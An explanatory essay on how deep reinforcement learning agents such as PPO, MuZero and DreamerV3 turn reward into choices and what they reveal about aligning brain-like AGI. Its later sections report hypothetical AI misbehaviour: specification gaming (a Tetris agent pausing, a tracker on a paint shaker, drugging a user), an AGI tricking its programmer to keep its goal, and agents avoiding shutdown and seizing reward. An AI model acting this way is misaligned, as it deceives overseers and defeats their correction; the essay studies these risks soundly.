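# What today's deep reinforcement learning agents can show about aligning brain-like AGI

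## Brain-like AGI and the case for studying existing agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do any intellectual work people can, including projects that run for years without anyone stepping in. Brain-like AGI is AGI that learns by the same principles as the human brain. It would start with almost no knowledge, build a model of the world from experience, and acquire its goals from a reward signal. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has written a long online series on how to make such a system safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the latest revision of the series, he describes the brain as running "a yet-to-be-invented variation on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning".

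Byrnes is concerned with alignment, which he defines in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) as the challenge of building an AGI that has the motivations its designers had in mind. He leaves open what those motivations should be, so a system that only wants to design a better solar cell counts as aligned if that is what its designers intended. Since nobody has built a brain-like AGI, researchers can study its alignment only by argument and by studying existing agents that share some of its parts.

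### How a reinforcement learning agent comes to value things

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what happens to it, without showing it the correct answers. The program, which researchers call an agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number, the reward, at each step. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Programmers write the reward function for artificial agents, and evolution has fixed it in animals. A chess program's reward function can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

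Rewards like these arrive late and rarely, so the agent needs a way to judge whether a position halfway through the game is promising. It uses a value function, or critic, which estimates how much future reward a state or a plan will bring. The agent learns this estimate from experience, whereas the reward function is given and scores what has already happened. Another learned part, the actor or policy, chooses the actions. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. Researchers call an agent model-based if it uses such a model for planning or for training its policy, and model-free if it doesn't. In deep reinforcement learning, the learned parts are neural networks.

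The standard way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent has slightly more information than before, so it moves its previous estimate a little towards its new one. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) credits Richard Sutton with the theory of temporal-difference learning and with the actor-critic class of algorithms, in which an actor and a critic learn side by side.

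Suppose that an agent is looking for cheese in a maze. It stands in a corridor that its critic values at 0.5, and it steps to a junction that its critic values at 1. The step itself brings a reward of 0. The agent also applies a discount, here 0.9, which makes reward one step away count for slightly less than reward now. The error is then

reward + discount × value of the next state − value of the present state = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4.

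The agent corrects only part of the error each time, because a single step may have been a fluke. With a learning rate of 0.1, it adds a tenth of the error, 0.04, to the corridor's value, which rises from 0.5 to 0.54. If the junction's value stays at 1, the corridor's value reaches about 0.76 after ten passes in all and approaches 0.9 with more visits. The actor can learn from the same error. A positive error means the step turned out better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to take it again.

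The agent received no reward in this example. The corridor gained value only because the junction already had some, so if the junction's value was wrong, the agent has copied part of the error one square back. In a neural network, updating one corridor's value also changes the values of other places the network represents similarly, including places the agent has never visited. Which places change depends on the features the network has come to rely on, and the designer does not choose those features directly.

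### A learning brain and a steering brain

Byrnes maps this scheme onto the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026). He sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs start out random and become useful only through learning during life. He estimates that over 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which the genome wires up in advance.

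Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to the dull, specific rules in tax software, such as one that attaches a certain form to returns from a certain state. One rule in the Steering Subsystem produces goosebumps when the animal is cold. Another responds to under-nourishment by producing a feeling of hunger and starting to reward the cortex for getting food. Byrnes says signals of this second type steer the cortex, and are the main reason a squirrel's cortex learns to do things useful to a squirrel and a human's learns to do things useful to a human, although the two learning algorithms are roughly alike. He grants that this is a simplified story.

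The brain processes visual input in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary, though some writers regard it as clumsy design. A mouse should flee from an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a bird. The visual cortex may well learn to detect such blobs, but because it learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold that pattern, or connect them to the circuit for running away. The hardwired reaction therefore needs its own hardwired detector. For the same reason, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts like debt or popularity. A programmer writing the reward function of a brain-like AGI would face a similar problem, because the concepts that matter most, such as what a person wants, would be somewhere in a large learned model with no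 labels on it.

Byrnes expects that the steering part of an artificial system will need some drives, including curiosity, for general intelligence, at least early in training when the system knows nothing. He considers the human social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness optional, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these instincts and are nonetheless intelligent. Developers could also add any number of drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He thinks developers would by default include curiosity and a drive that suits their business, and would leave out the social instincts unless someone works out how these function and persuades developers to include them. His announcement uses MuZero, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, to illustrate that kindness does not appear by itself. With a reward that is always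 0, MuZero would produce random outputs forever and would not "start fighting for justice".

Neuroscientists and psychologists dispute parts of this picture. Byrnes summarises their positions in his announcement, though he warns that the summary is a caricature. He lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter of learning from scratch. He expects opposition from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the view that the cortex starts out able to do useful things. The picture also resembles the triune brain, a discredited theory that stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong and keeps only the division of labour.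 In his version, both subsystems are at least as old as the vertebrates, and both have grown since.

If the opponents are right, an agent that starts from random weights resembles a human less than Byrnes supposes, and some of what makes people decent may be built into the cortex. The engineering question would remain, because a company can build a machine that learns from scratch under a reward function whether or not the brain works that way. The machine's goals would still depend on that function and on what the machine learned from it.

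### Two ways for the goals to go wrong

The motivation of this kind of agent can differ from the designer's intention in two ways. The reward function may fail to express what the designer wanted, or the value function may fail to track the reward. Byrnes uses "outer alignment" for agreement between the reward function and the designer's intention, and "inner alignment" for agreement between the value function and the reward.

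Specification gaming, or outer misalignment, means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designer did not want. Byrnes's post on the alignment problem describes an AI trained to play Tetris that learned to survive forever by pausing the game. The learning itself worked correctly, because a paused game is not lost under the rule as written. Byrnes adds that no principled line separates exploiting a loophole from finding a clever solution the designer had not thought of, so a method that searches for clever solutions will also find loopholes.

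Goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right, and they kept doing so after experimenters moved the coin. In every training level, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin. Going right is a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal during training but differs from it elsewhere.

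In the maze calculation, specification gaming would come from the reward term. A programmer who gave points for movement to encourage exploration might get an agent that walks in circles. Goal misgeneralization would come from the learned values. Even if the reward were exactly right, 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise, the critic could have learned to assign high value to a corner where the cheese always lay. Rewriting the reward function more carefully therefore helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the second. The terms "inner" and "outer" come from a 2019 paper, *Risks From Learned Optimization*, where they describe a somewhat different situation in which an outer search process such as evolution produces a learner from scratch. Byrnes uses them for a learner whose reward function a programmer has written, and warns readers not to confuse the two uses.

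### Where language models differ

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, so it learns to produce what a person would have written. This is imitative learning. Developers then adjust the model, partly by reinforcement learning, but by then it already behaves in largely human ways, whereas the maze agent has no meaningful behaviour until reward shapes it. Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, a claim that other researchers contest, and that imitation also explains why they respond fairly sensibly to instructions. He concludes that one cannot extrapolate from their good conduct to brain-like AGI. Sutton draws a similar contrast about capability. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he points out that no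 animal learns from examples of the correct output, because nobody can show it how its muscles should twitch. He also objects that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it.

### Groups that want to build such systems

Several new companies are building AI that learns from experience. The closest to a pure reinforcement learning programme is Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory under David Silver, who led the reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind. The company dates from November 2025 and Silver became a director in January 2026, according to company filings cited in Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). Christ's College, Cambridge, where he studied, lists him as its chief executive and gives his aim as building superintelligent agents with reinforcement learning.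 Huang and Lin, writing for an investor in the company, give the fullest description in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They write that Silver wants a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills upwards, with no pre-training and no imitation. If the company keeps to that, its system would lack the imitative pre-training that Byrnes credits for the good behaviour of language models.

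This laboratory has no public results to judge it by yet. A 2026 FutureSearch forecast gives a 33% chance that its first result will be in games or simulated environments, an 18% chance that it will be in mathematics, and a 23% chance that there will be no result by the end of 2028. The forecast is based partly on early recruits' past work on Atari games and on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun. The laboratory's first public evidence may well resemble existing experiments.

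Oak Lab is younger. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced it in July 2026, when they left Keen Technologies, another company pursuing AGI. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* quotes its long-term goal of an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power the human brain uses. Javed says in the Sequoia Capital interview that this is impossible with current technology, but he thinks five to ten years of cheaper computing and the right algorithms could change that. The design comes from Sutton's abstract *The Oak Architecture*, which describes a model-based reinforcement learning system in which every component learns continually, every weight has its own adjustable learning rate, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions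 for itself. This is close to what Byrnes means by brain-like AGI, although Sutton treats animals as inspiration rather than a blueprint. The company is still a small team with a research plan, and Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

AMI Labs, whose team includes the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, is often grouped with these efforts, but the label "brain-like AGI" fits it less well. On its website, AMI Labs promises world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, predict the consequences of actions, and allow a system to plan "subject to safety guardrails". It mentions neither reinforcement learning nor reward there. Its systems would have a world model and plan with it, as brain-like AGI would, but they might not share its way of acquiring goals, which is where Byrnes sees the danger.

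### What a stand-in can answer

None of these groups has a brain-like AGI to examine, and Byrnes forecasts one in 5 to 25 years, though he is unsure of both ends of that range. Evidence therefore has to come from similar systems. If Byrnes is right about the brain, humans have the whole architecture, but nobody can change a person's innate drives and rerun their childhood. Language models are far more capable than any game-playing agent, but they acquire their behaviour differently. Agents such as MuZero and DreamerV3, a model-based agent that learns largely from imagined experience, have a reward function written in code, a learned value function and a learned world model. Researchers can train a hundred copies of a small agent, change a single thing, and inspect the networks afterwards.

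These agents also lack much that a brain-like AGI would have. Most stop learning when training ends, while a brain-like AGI would keep learning in use, so passing a test would be weaker evidence of how it would behave later. Their world models are also crude. MuZero does learn a model and plan with it, which is hard to square with a literal reading of Sutton's claim in the interview that the field has no instance of this. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does it with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend and identifies a real gap between current agents and brain-like AGI. Nearly every reward function in the research literature is also what Byrnes calls behaviourist, meaning it depends only on outward behaviour and its effects. He believes that human social instincts depend partly on what a person is thinking. If he is right, we can learn little about those instincts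 from the agents researchers usually study.

Byrnes rejects inferences from language models to brain-like AGI because the algorithms differ profoundly. The same caution applies, in a milder form, to his use of the Tetris player and MuZero, since he says the variation on model-based reinforcement learning he has in mind has not yet been invented. How much the caution matters depends on what one wants to learn from these agents.

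Today's agents are most useful as stand-ins for studying what the learning rule does. The arithmetic that moved the corridor from 0.5 to 0.54 is the same in a toy maze as in any larger system that uses the rule, and a single clean experiment can refute a general claim, such as that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal. The findings would fail to apply only if the future system learned by some other rule, which is possible but would also make it less of a reinforcement learner.

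Failure rates are harder to generalize. Suppose that 30 of 100 trained agents pursue a proxy goal when the test levels change. That rate is specific to those agents, levels and test, and there is no reason to expect 30% anywhere else. Comparisons may generalize better. If agents trained on more varied levels fail less often, and this holds across several games and several kinds of agent, it becomes reasonable to expect that more varied training would also reduce failures in a system nobody has built, though not by the same amount.

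Existing agents provide the least evidence about how severe a failure would be in a more capable agent. The Tetris player did no harm because pausing was the worst thing it could do. Byrnes worries about systems that care about the state of the world weeks or months ahead and can plan flexibly towards it, since almost any such goal gives them a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain money and influence. Game-playing agents rarely look that far ahead. With the discount of 0.9 from the maze, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of an immediate one. Researchers generally set the discount closer to 1, but the games themselves end after minutes or hours. A harmless failure in such an agent is therefore only weak evidence about whether the same failure would be harmless or catastrophic in an AGI.

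## How MuZero, DreamerV3 and model-free agents turn reward into choices

In the maze, learning raised the corridor's value from 0.5 to 0.54. The agent still needs a process that turns values into a step left or right. Some agents use decision-time planning. At each move, they use a world model to search over imagined futures, and the critic estimates how good the end points are. Others act directly from a trained policy, without looking ahead.

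If the critic were deleted after training, DreamerV3 and an agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method, would behave exactly as before, but MuZero would lose the value estimates that guide its search. So when an agent pursues the wrong goal, the mistake could be in the reward function, a learned prediction of the reward, the critic or the actor, and the agent's design determines which of these control its behaviour.

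### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with two phases. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then updates the actor and the critic on this batch, and the copies start again with the new policy.

For each recorded action, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better things went after the action than the critic had predicted. The estimate adds up temporal-difference errors like the one in the maze. If δₜ is the error at step t, γ is the discount, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the programmer picks, then

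advantage at step t = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Moving from the corridor to the junction gave an error of 0.4. If the agent finds the cheese on its next step and the episode ends, the reward is 1. The critic valued the junction at 1, so the second error is 0 and the advantage of entering the junction stays at 0.4. If someone has removed the cheese, the second error is −1. With λ at 0.95, the second error has a weight of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the advantage becomes 0.4 − 0.855 = −0.455 and entering the junction counts as a bad move.

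λ also controls how much the critic's mistakes affect the actor. When λ is 0, only the first error counts, so the actor would learn that entering the junction was good even in the maze without cheese. When λ is 1, the recorded rewards count in full, and the critic supplies only the starting estimate and an estimate of the rewards after the recording ends.

The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Large changes are risky, because the batch only covers what the old policy did. PPO therefore computes the ratio between an action's new and old probability, and maximises the average over the batch of

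min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage),

where clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the old policy entered the junction with probability 0.5. With an advantage of 0.4, the objective improves until the probability reaches 0.6, and raising it further brings no gain. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, while clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82.

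The critic learns from the same batch, by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the returns. When the agent acts, however, it only samples from the actor's probabilities. The critic has influenced those probabilities through past updates and has no other route to behaviour. (Some programmers let the two share layers of one network, in which case training the critic also changes the features that the actor uses. Schulman and colleagues kept them separate in the robotics experiments.)

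The critic is therefore an unreliable guide to what a PPO agent will do. It might assign high value to cheese while the actor has learned to run to the corner where the cheese used to be, in which case the agent would run to the corner. Any goal the agent has at test time must be in the actor, perhaps only as a set of habits. A large actor could learn to represent goals or even to plan internally, but the algorithm doesn't require it.

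PPO is also used to train language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same clipped objective, with a learned value function for estimating advantages, as background to its own training method.

### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind's AlphaZero searched through future positions in chess, shogi and Go with a perfect simulator, since its programmers had supplied the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which searches with a model it learns itself. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

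MuZero's model has three parts:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a probability for each action, so it contains both the critic and the actor.

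After the representation network has processed the real observations, MuZero searches entirely over hidden states and never generates the boards or screens that its candidate actions would lead to.

To train the model, the algorithm picks a stretch of a past game, feeds in the actions the agent took, and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward, value and policy with targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari it is the discounted reward over the next several steps, plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The policy target is the share of its search that MuZero gave to each action at that point in the game. The loss is the sum of the three errors over all the steps, plus a small penalty on large weights.

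Because the policy target comes from search, the actor gradually learns to choose the moves that search would have chosen, without having to search. The improved actor then guides later searches towards better moves. No term in the loss depends on whether the board can be reconstructed from the hidden state.

### A search worked by hand

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows the most promising moves through the tree of futures explored so far. When it reaches a new state, it adds that state to the tree and asks the networks for a reward, a value and action probabilities. It then passes the resulting estimate back along the path. At every state on the way, it picks the action with the highest score:

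score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(visits to all actions) / (1 + visits to this action).

Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations that took the action, or 0 if there are none yet, and P is the probability that the actor gives the action. The second term favours actions that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried. The full formula also has a logarithmic term, which barely changes the 1.25 in a short search. MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1 where necessary.

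Suppose the agent stands at a fork. Its actor gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. The model predicts no reward for the first step in either direction. The critic values the state on the left at 0.3 and the state on the right at 1, because the cheese is one step beyond it. With a discount of 0.9, a simulation to the left returns 0.27 and one to the right returns 0.9. For simplicity, assume that deeper simulations return the same estimates.

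| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Action tried | Total visits (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left, to break the tie | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | left | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.71 | right | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.33 | right | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.23 | right | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.18 | right | 2, 4 |

The actor gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, so the first two simulations go left. By the third, the bonus for the untried action outweighs this difference, and the search goes right and finds the better branch. MuZero chooses actions in proportion to how often the search visited them, so it goes right with probability 2/3. Training will also move the actor's probabilities towards 1/3 for left and 2/3 for right.

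Now suppose that in every training maze the cheese lay in a corner one step beyond the left branch, and the critic learned to value the corner. In a new maze the corner is empty, but the critic still values the state on the left at 1, so the first simulation there returns 0.9. A second simulation can go one step further, into the corner. If the dynamics network has learned that cheese brings reward, it predicts no reward there. Provided the critic also predicts no later reward, the simulation returns 0 and the average for left falls to 0.45. If the dynamics network has instead learned that the corner brings reward, the second simulation returns 0.9 again, and more search repeats the mistake.

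Search can therefore correct a bad critic only within the steps it looks ahead, and only if the predicted rewards are right. MuZero doesn't use the real reward function when choosing an action. Even when a simulation goes past the end of a game, MuZero uses the value its network predicts, whereas AlphaZero would have used the game's result from its simulator.

The benefit of search also depends on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero kept benefiting from searches far longer than those used in training. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to acting from the trained policy alone. An Atari-playing MuZero that pursued a proxy goal might therefore be choosing its actions mostly from that policy, with little contribution from search. Researchers who want to study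 planning towards a wrong goal would do better with a task like Go, where more search clearly improves play.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's model only needs to be right about value, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea exact. Take a model, a policy π, and any function v that gives each state a number. The model's Bellman operator, T, computes a one-step estimate for each state s:

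(T v)(s) = expected value of [reward + γ × v(next state)],

where π chooses the action and the model supplies the reward and the next state. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every policy and every function in the sets.

For example, suppose that going right leads to a room with a blue door, but the model predicts a room with a red door. If v gives both rooms a value of 1, the estimate is 0.9 either way, so the wrong model is equivalent to the true one. If we add a second function that gives the blue room 1 and the red room 0, the wrong model's estimate under that function is 0 instead of 0.9. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, until at most the true one remains.

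A model that only has to match the environment on a few functions can still differ from it in many ways. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 180 independent numbers. Grimm and colleagues' bound allows up to 100 dimensions of freedom in a model that agrees with the environment on two independent policies and five independent functions.

In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. Even when this requirement covers every possible policy, many models can meet it, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment. These models can be arbitrarily wrong about features that never affect value, such as the background of an image. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the model's error in these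 long-run values.

The result helps efficiency but complicates alignment, because "value" here means value under the reward function that the programmer wrote. If the programmer forgot to penalise broken vases, MuZero's model could treat a room with a broken vase and a room with an intact one as the same. A researcher who inspected the model to check whether the agent foresaw the damage might find no trace of a vase, even though the agent's plan would break it. Adding a penalty later would not be enough by itself, because the model would first have to learn to tell the two rooms apart.

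The guarantee about best policies also requires a model that is right about every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues show that leaving out even one can make the guarantee fail. MuZero trains on games that its own recent versions played, so its model may well be wrong about plans unlike those in the games. Researchers have since tested this by measuring the trained model directly.

### DreamerV3

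DreamerV3 trains its actor on experience simulated by its world model, and doesn't use the model to plan when it acts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues first described the algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and the Nature version is *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still calls it a representative framework of its kind.

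The world model is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from step to step. At each step, an encoder compresses the current image into a short code. The model updates its memory with the previous code and action, and a network called the dynamics predictor predicts the new code from memory alone. Other parts use the memory and the encoder's code to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the image. Training improves these predictions and brings the predicted codes closer to the encoder's. Once the predicted codes are accurate enough, the model can run without images by feeding them back in.

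The algorithm then trains the actor and critic on imagined experience. Starting from a state in the agent's records, the actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. A horizon this short would miss most rewards, so the critic estimates what lies beyond it. Its training target is the λ-return, which the algorithm computes backwards from the end of the imagined sequence:

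return = reward + γ × [(1 − λ) × critic's estimate + λ × return from the next step on].

If the model predicts that the episode has ended, the part after the plus sign becomes zero. At the last step, the return is the critic's estimate.

A sequence might pass through two squares without reward and end at a junction that the critic values at 1. With a discount of 0.9, the return from the second square is 0.9. If the critic currently values that square at only 0.5 and λ is 0.95, the return from the first square is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.79. A one-step update would have had a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The λ-return thus carries the junction's value back two squares at once, along with any error in it. DreamerV3's discount is 0.997, so values spread much further than in the maze.

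The actor learns in much the same way as in PPO, from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Unlike in PPO, the rewards in these returns are predictions, so DreamerV3's actor never trains on the game's own rewards. The critic also trains, at a lower weight, on recorded sequences with their real rewards.

A wrong reward predictor can therefore teach the actor a wrong goal. If the predictor has linked reward to the corner of the maze instead of the cheese, the actor will practise going to the corner in imagination. Training can correct this only if some mazes have the cheese elsewhere, so that the model can learn from records of the agent reaching the corner and receiving no reward. If the cheese is always in the corner, a predictor that links reward to the corner fits the records as well as one that links it to the cheese.

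DreamerV3 chooses actions by sampling from its actor network "without lookahead planning", in the words of the 2023 paper. It needs the encoder and memory to supply the actor's input, but it doesn't need the reward predictor, image decoder or critic to choose actions.

DreamerV3 also learns a different kind of model from MuZero's. Hafner and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks while preventing either the reward and value signals or the image-reconstruction signal from shaping the model's internal codes. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. A broken vase changes the image, so a model trained to reconstruct images is more likely to represent the break even if no reward depends on it. That would make DreamerV3 the better agent for studying whether a system can represent a harm that doesn't affect its reward.

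DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In the open-ended video game Minecraft, it learned without human examples to gather materials, craft tools and find a diamond. It succeeded within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, each of which took nine days on one graphics processor. However, the researchers simplified the task by giving the agent ready-made crafting commands and making blocks faster to break.

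### What Dreamer 4 changed

DreamerV3 learns its model, critic and actor together while it plays. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns in stages from recordings, without playing. Its world model is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with two billion parameters. It first learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. The researchers derived these rewards from events logged in the recordings. Finally, they freeze the transformer and improve the policy by reinforcement learning in imagination.

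That last stage includes a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The policy update also uses only the sign of the advantage, so an outcome slightly better than expected counts as much as one that is much better. The network's design lets the current task influence the model's predictions only through the agent's actions. Without this restriction, the model might learn to predict diamonds whenever the task was to find one.

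Dreamer 4 never acted in the game during training. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it crafted a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, crafted an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. Its success rate is not comparable with DreamerV3's because it used a mouse and keyboard and had no crafting commands. People also wrote a fixed sequence of task prompts that led it through the intermediate steps, so some of what looks like a long-term goal in Dreamer 4 is in that sequence.

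The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares Dreamer 4's training to that of language models. Both start with a large model trained on large, diverse datasets, then train a policy on sequences that the model generates. Dreamer 4 has a far richer world model, but its policy begins as an imitation of people, so it is not a clear improvement for studying brain-like AGI. If it behaved sensibly in a test, it would be hard to tell whether the reward or the human recordings were responsible.

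### Which parts match the brain

In Byrnes's account, a Thought Generator proposes thoughts, including plans, and a set of Thought Assessors, one of which is the critic, estimates what each would lead to. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* gives the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop. The thought of letting the programmer change its goal scores badly, because the cancer might then go uncured, so the system discards it. The thought of tricking the programmer scores well, and the AGI acts on it.

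For this story to apply, an agent needs a critic that evaluates plans before the agent acts, and a world model that includes the programmer. The table shows which agents have these parts in their published versions.

| Part | Byrnes's account of the brain | PPO | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Learned by predicting sensory input | Absent | Partial: predicts only reward, value and policy | Present | Present |
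| Critic | Evaluates thoughts as they arise | Partial: training only | Present | Partial: training only | Partial: training only |
| Reward source | Innate drives in the Steering Subsystem | Present: programmer's reward function | Present: programmer's reward function | Present: programmer's reward function, which the actor meets only as predictions | Partial: a predictor trained on logged events |
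| Planning when acting | Compares possible plans | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Learning throughout life | Continues indefinitely | Partial: learns from its own experience, then usually stops | Partial: same | Partial: same | Absent: never learns from its own play |
| Reward that reads internal states | Present, for example in social instincts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries are generous. MuZero's search goes through individual moves, whereas a person can consider changing jobs in a single thought without listing any muscle movements. In the last row, PPO's optional bonus and DreamerV3's built-in bonus for varied choices come closest to a reward that depends on internal states, because they depend on the actor's probabilities as well as on what the agent does. But these bonuses are part of the training objective, and the critic doesn't learn to predict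 them as rewards. Experimenters who want a reward based on internal states have to add one.

MuZero is the best stand-in for a critic that steers planning, especially in tasks where search changes the outcome. DreamerV3 is the best one for studying a rich world model learned from scratch, and what happens when an agent learns from its own predictions of reward. PPO has the fewest brain-like parts, so it is a useful control: a failure that also appears in PPO doesn't require a world model or planning. Dreamer 4 is better suited to questions about mixing imitation with reinforcement learning. None of these agents can stand in for a system that keeps learning after deployment unless researchers keep training them.

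No agent in the table combines DreamerV3's kind of world model with planning when it acts. TD-MPC2, which Hafner and colleagues use as a comparison, combines a policy network with planning over learned dynamics in robot-control tasks, so researchers could use it as well as MuZero to study planning. If a PPO agent runs to the wrong corner, that is evidence about what its actor learned. Applying the finding to Byrnes's cancer-curing AGI would require testing an agent that plans, to see whether search removes the mistake or helps the agent reach the wrong corner sooner.

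## Theoretical arguments from the learning algorithm to the agent's values

Nobody can yet observe an agent that runs a company or reads its own source code, so several researchers have tried to infer from the learning algorithm what such an agent would want. Byrnes concludes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that it would care about people only if its reward function made it. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it probably wouldn't want reward for its own sake. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that it would take control of whatever delivers its reward. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the agent scores its plans.

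### Byrnes's argument that the agent would be callous

Byrnes's title refers to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. His argument has four premises:

1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences by itself must have some method of finding the rare actions that succeed, because random actions almost never would. MuZero satisfies this on a small scale, since nobody beats a strong Go player by luck.
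2. Only two methods work in practice. One is imitating people. The other is consequentialism, which here means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. MuZero searches in roughly this way. PPO and DreamerV3 search only during training, by trial and error, and it is debatable whether the policy they end up with desires anything.
3. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms find whatever scores well on their objective, by any means available. Today's agents satisfy this only as far as their exploration reaches, and they can get stuck on the first strategy that works.
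4. Nobody knows how to write an objective about the real world that would still give good results under this kind of search. Today's agents can't test this premise, because their objectives concern games and simulated bodies.

Byrnes concludes that a brain-like AGI would be callous by default. Unless its reward function made it care about people, it would cooperate with them when that served its goals and betray them when it didn't. He calls its algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a mild objective such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

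The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Byrnes defends in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton. They had proposed using a neural network as the reward function. If a user asked to get fitter, the network would combine measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and would gradually change in response to the user's satisfaction. Byrnes answers that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and the hours of sleep by drugging the user. Adding satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force the user to report being satisfied.

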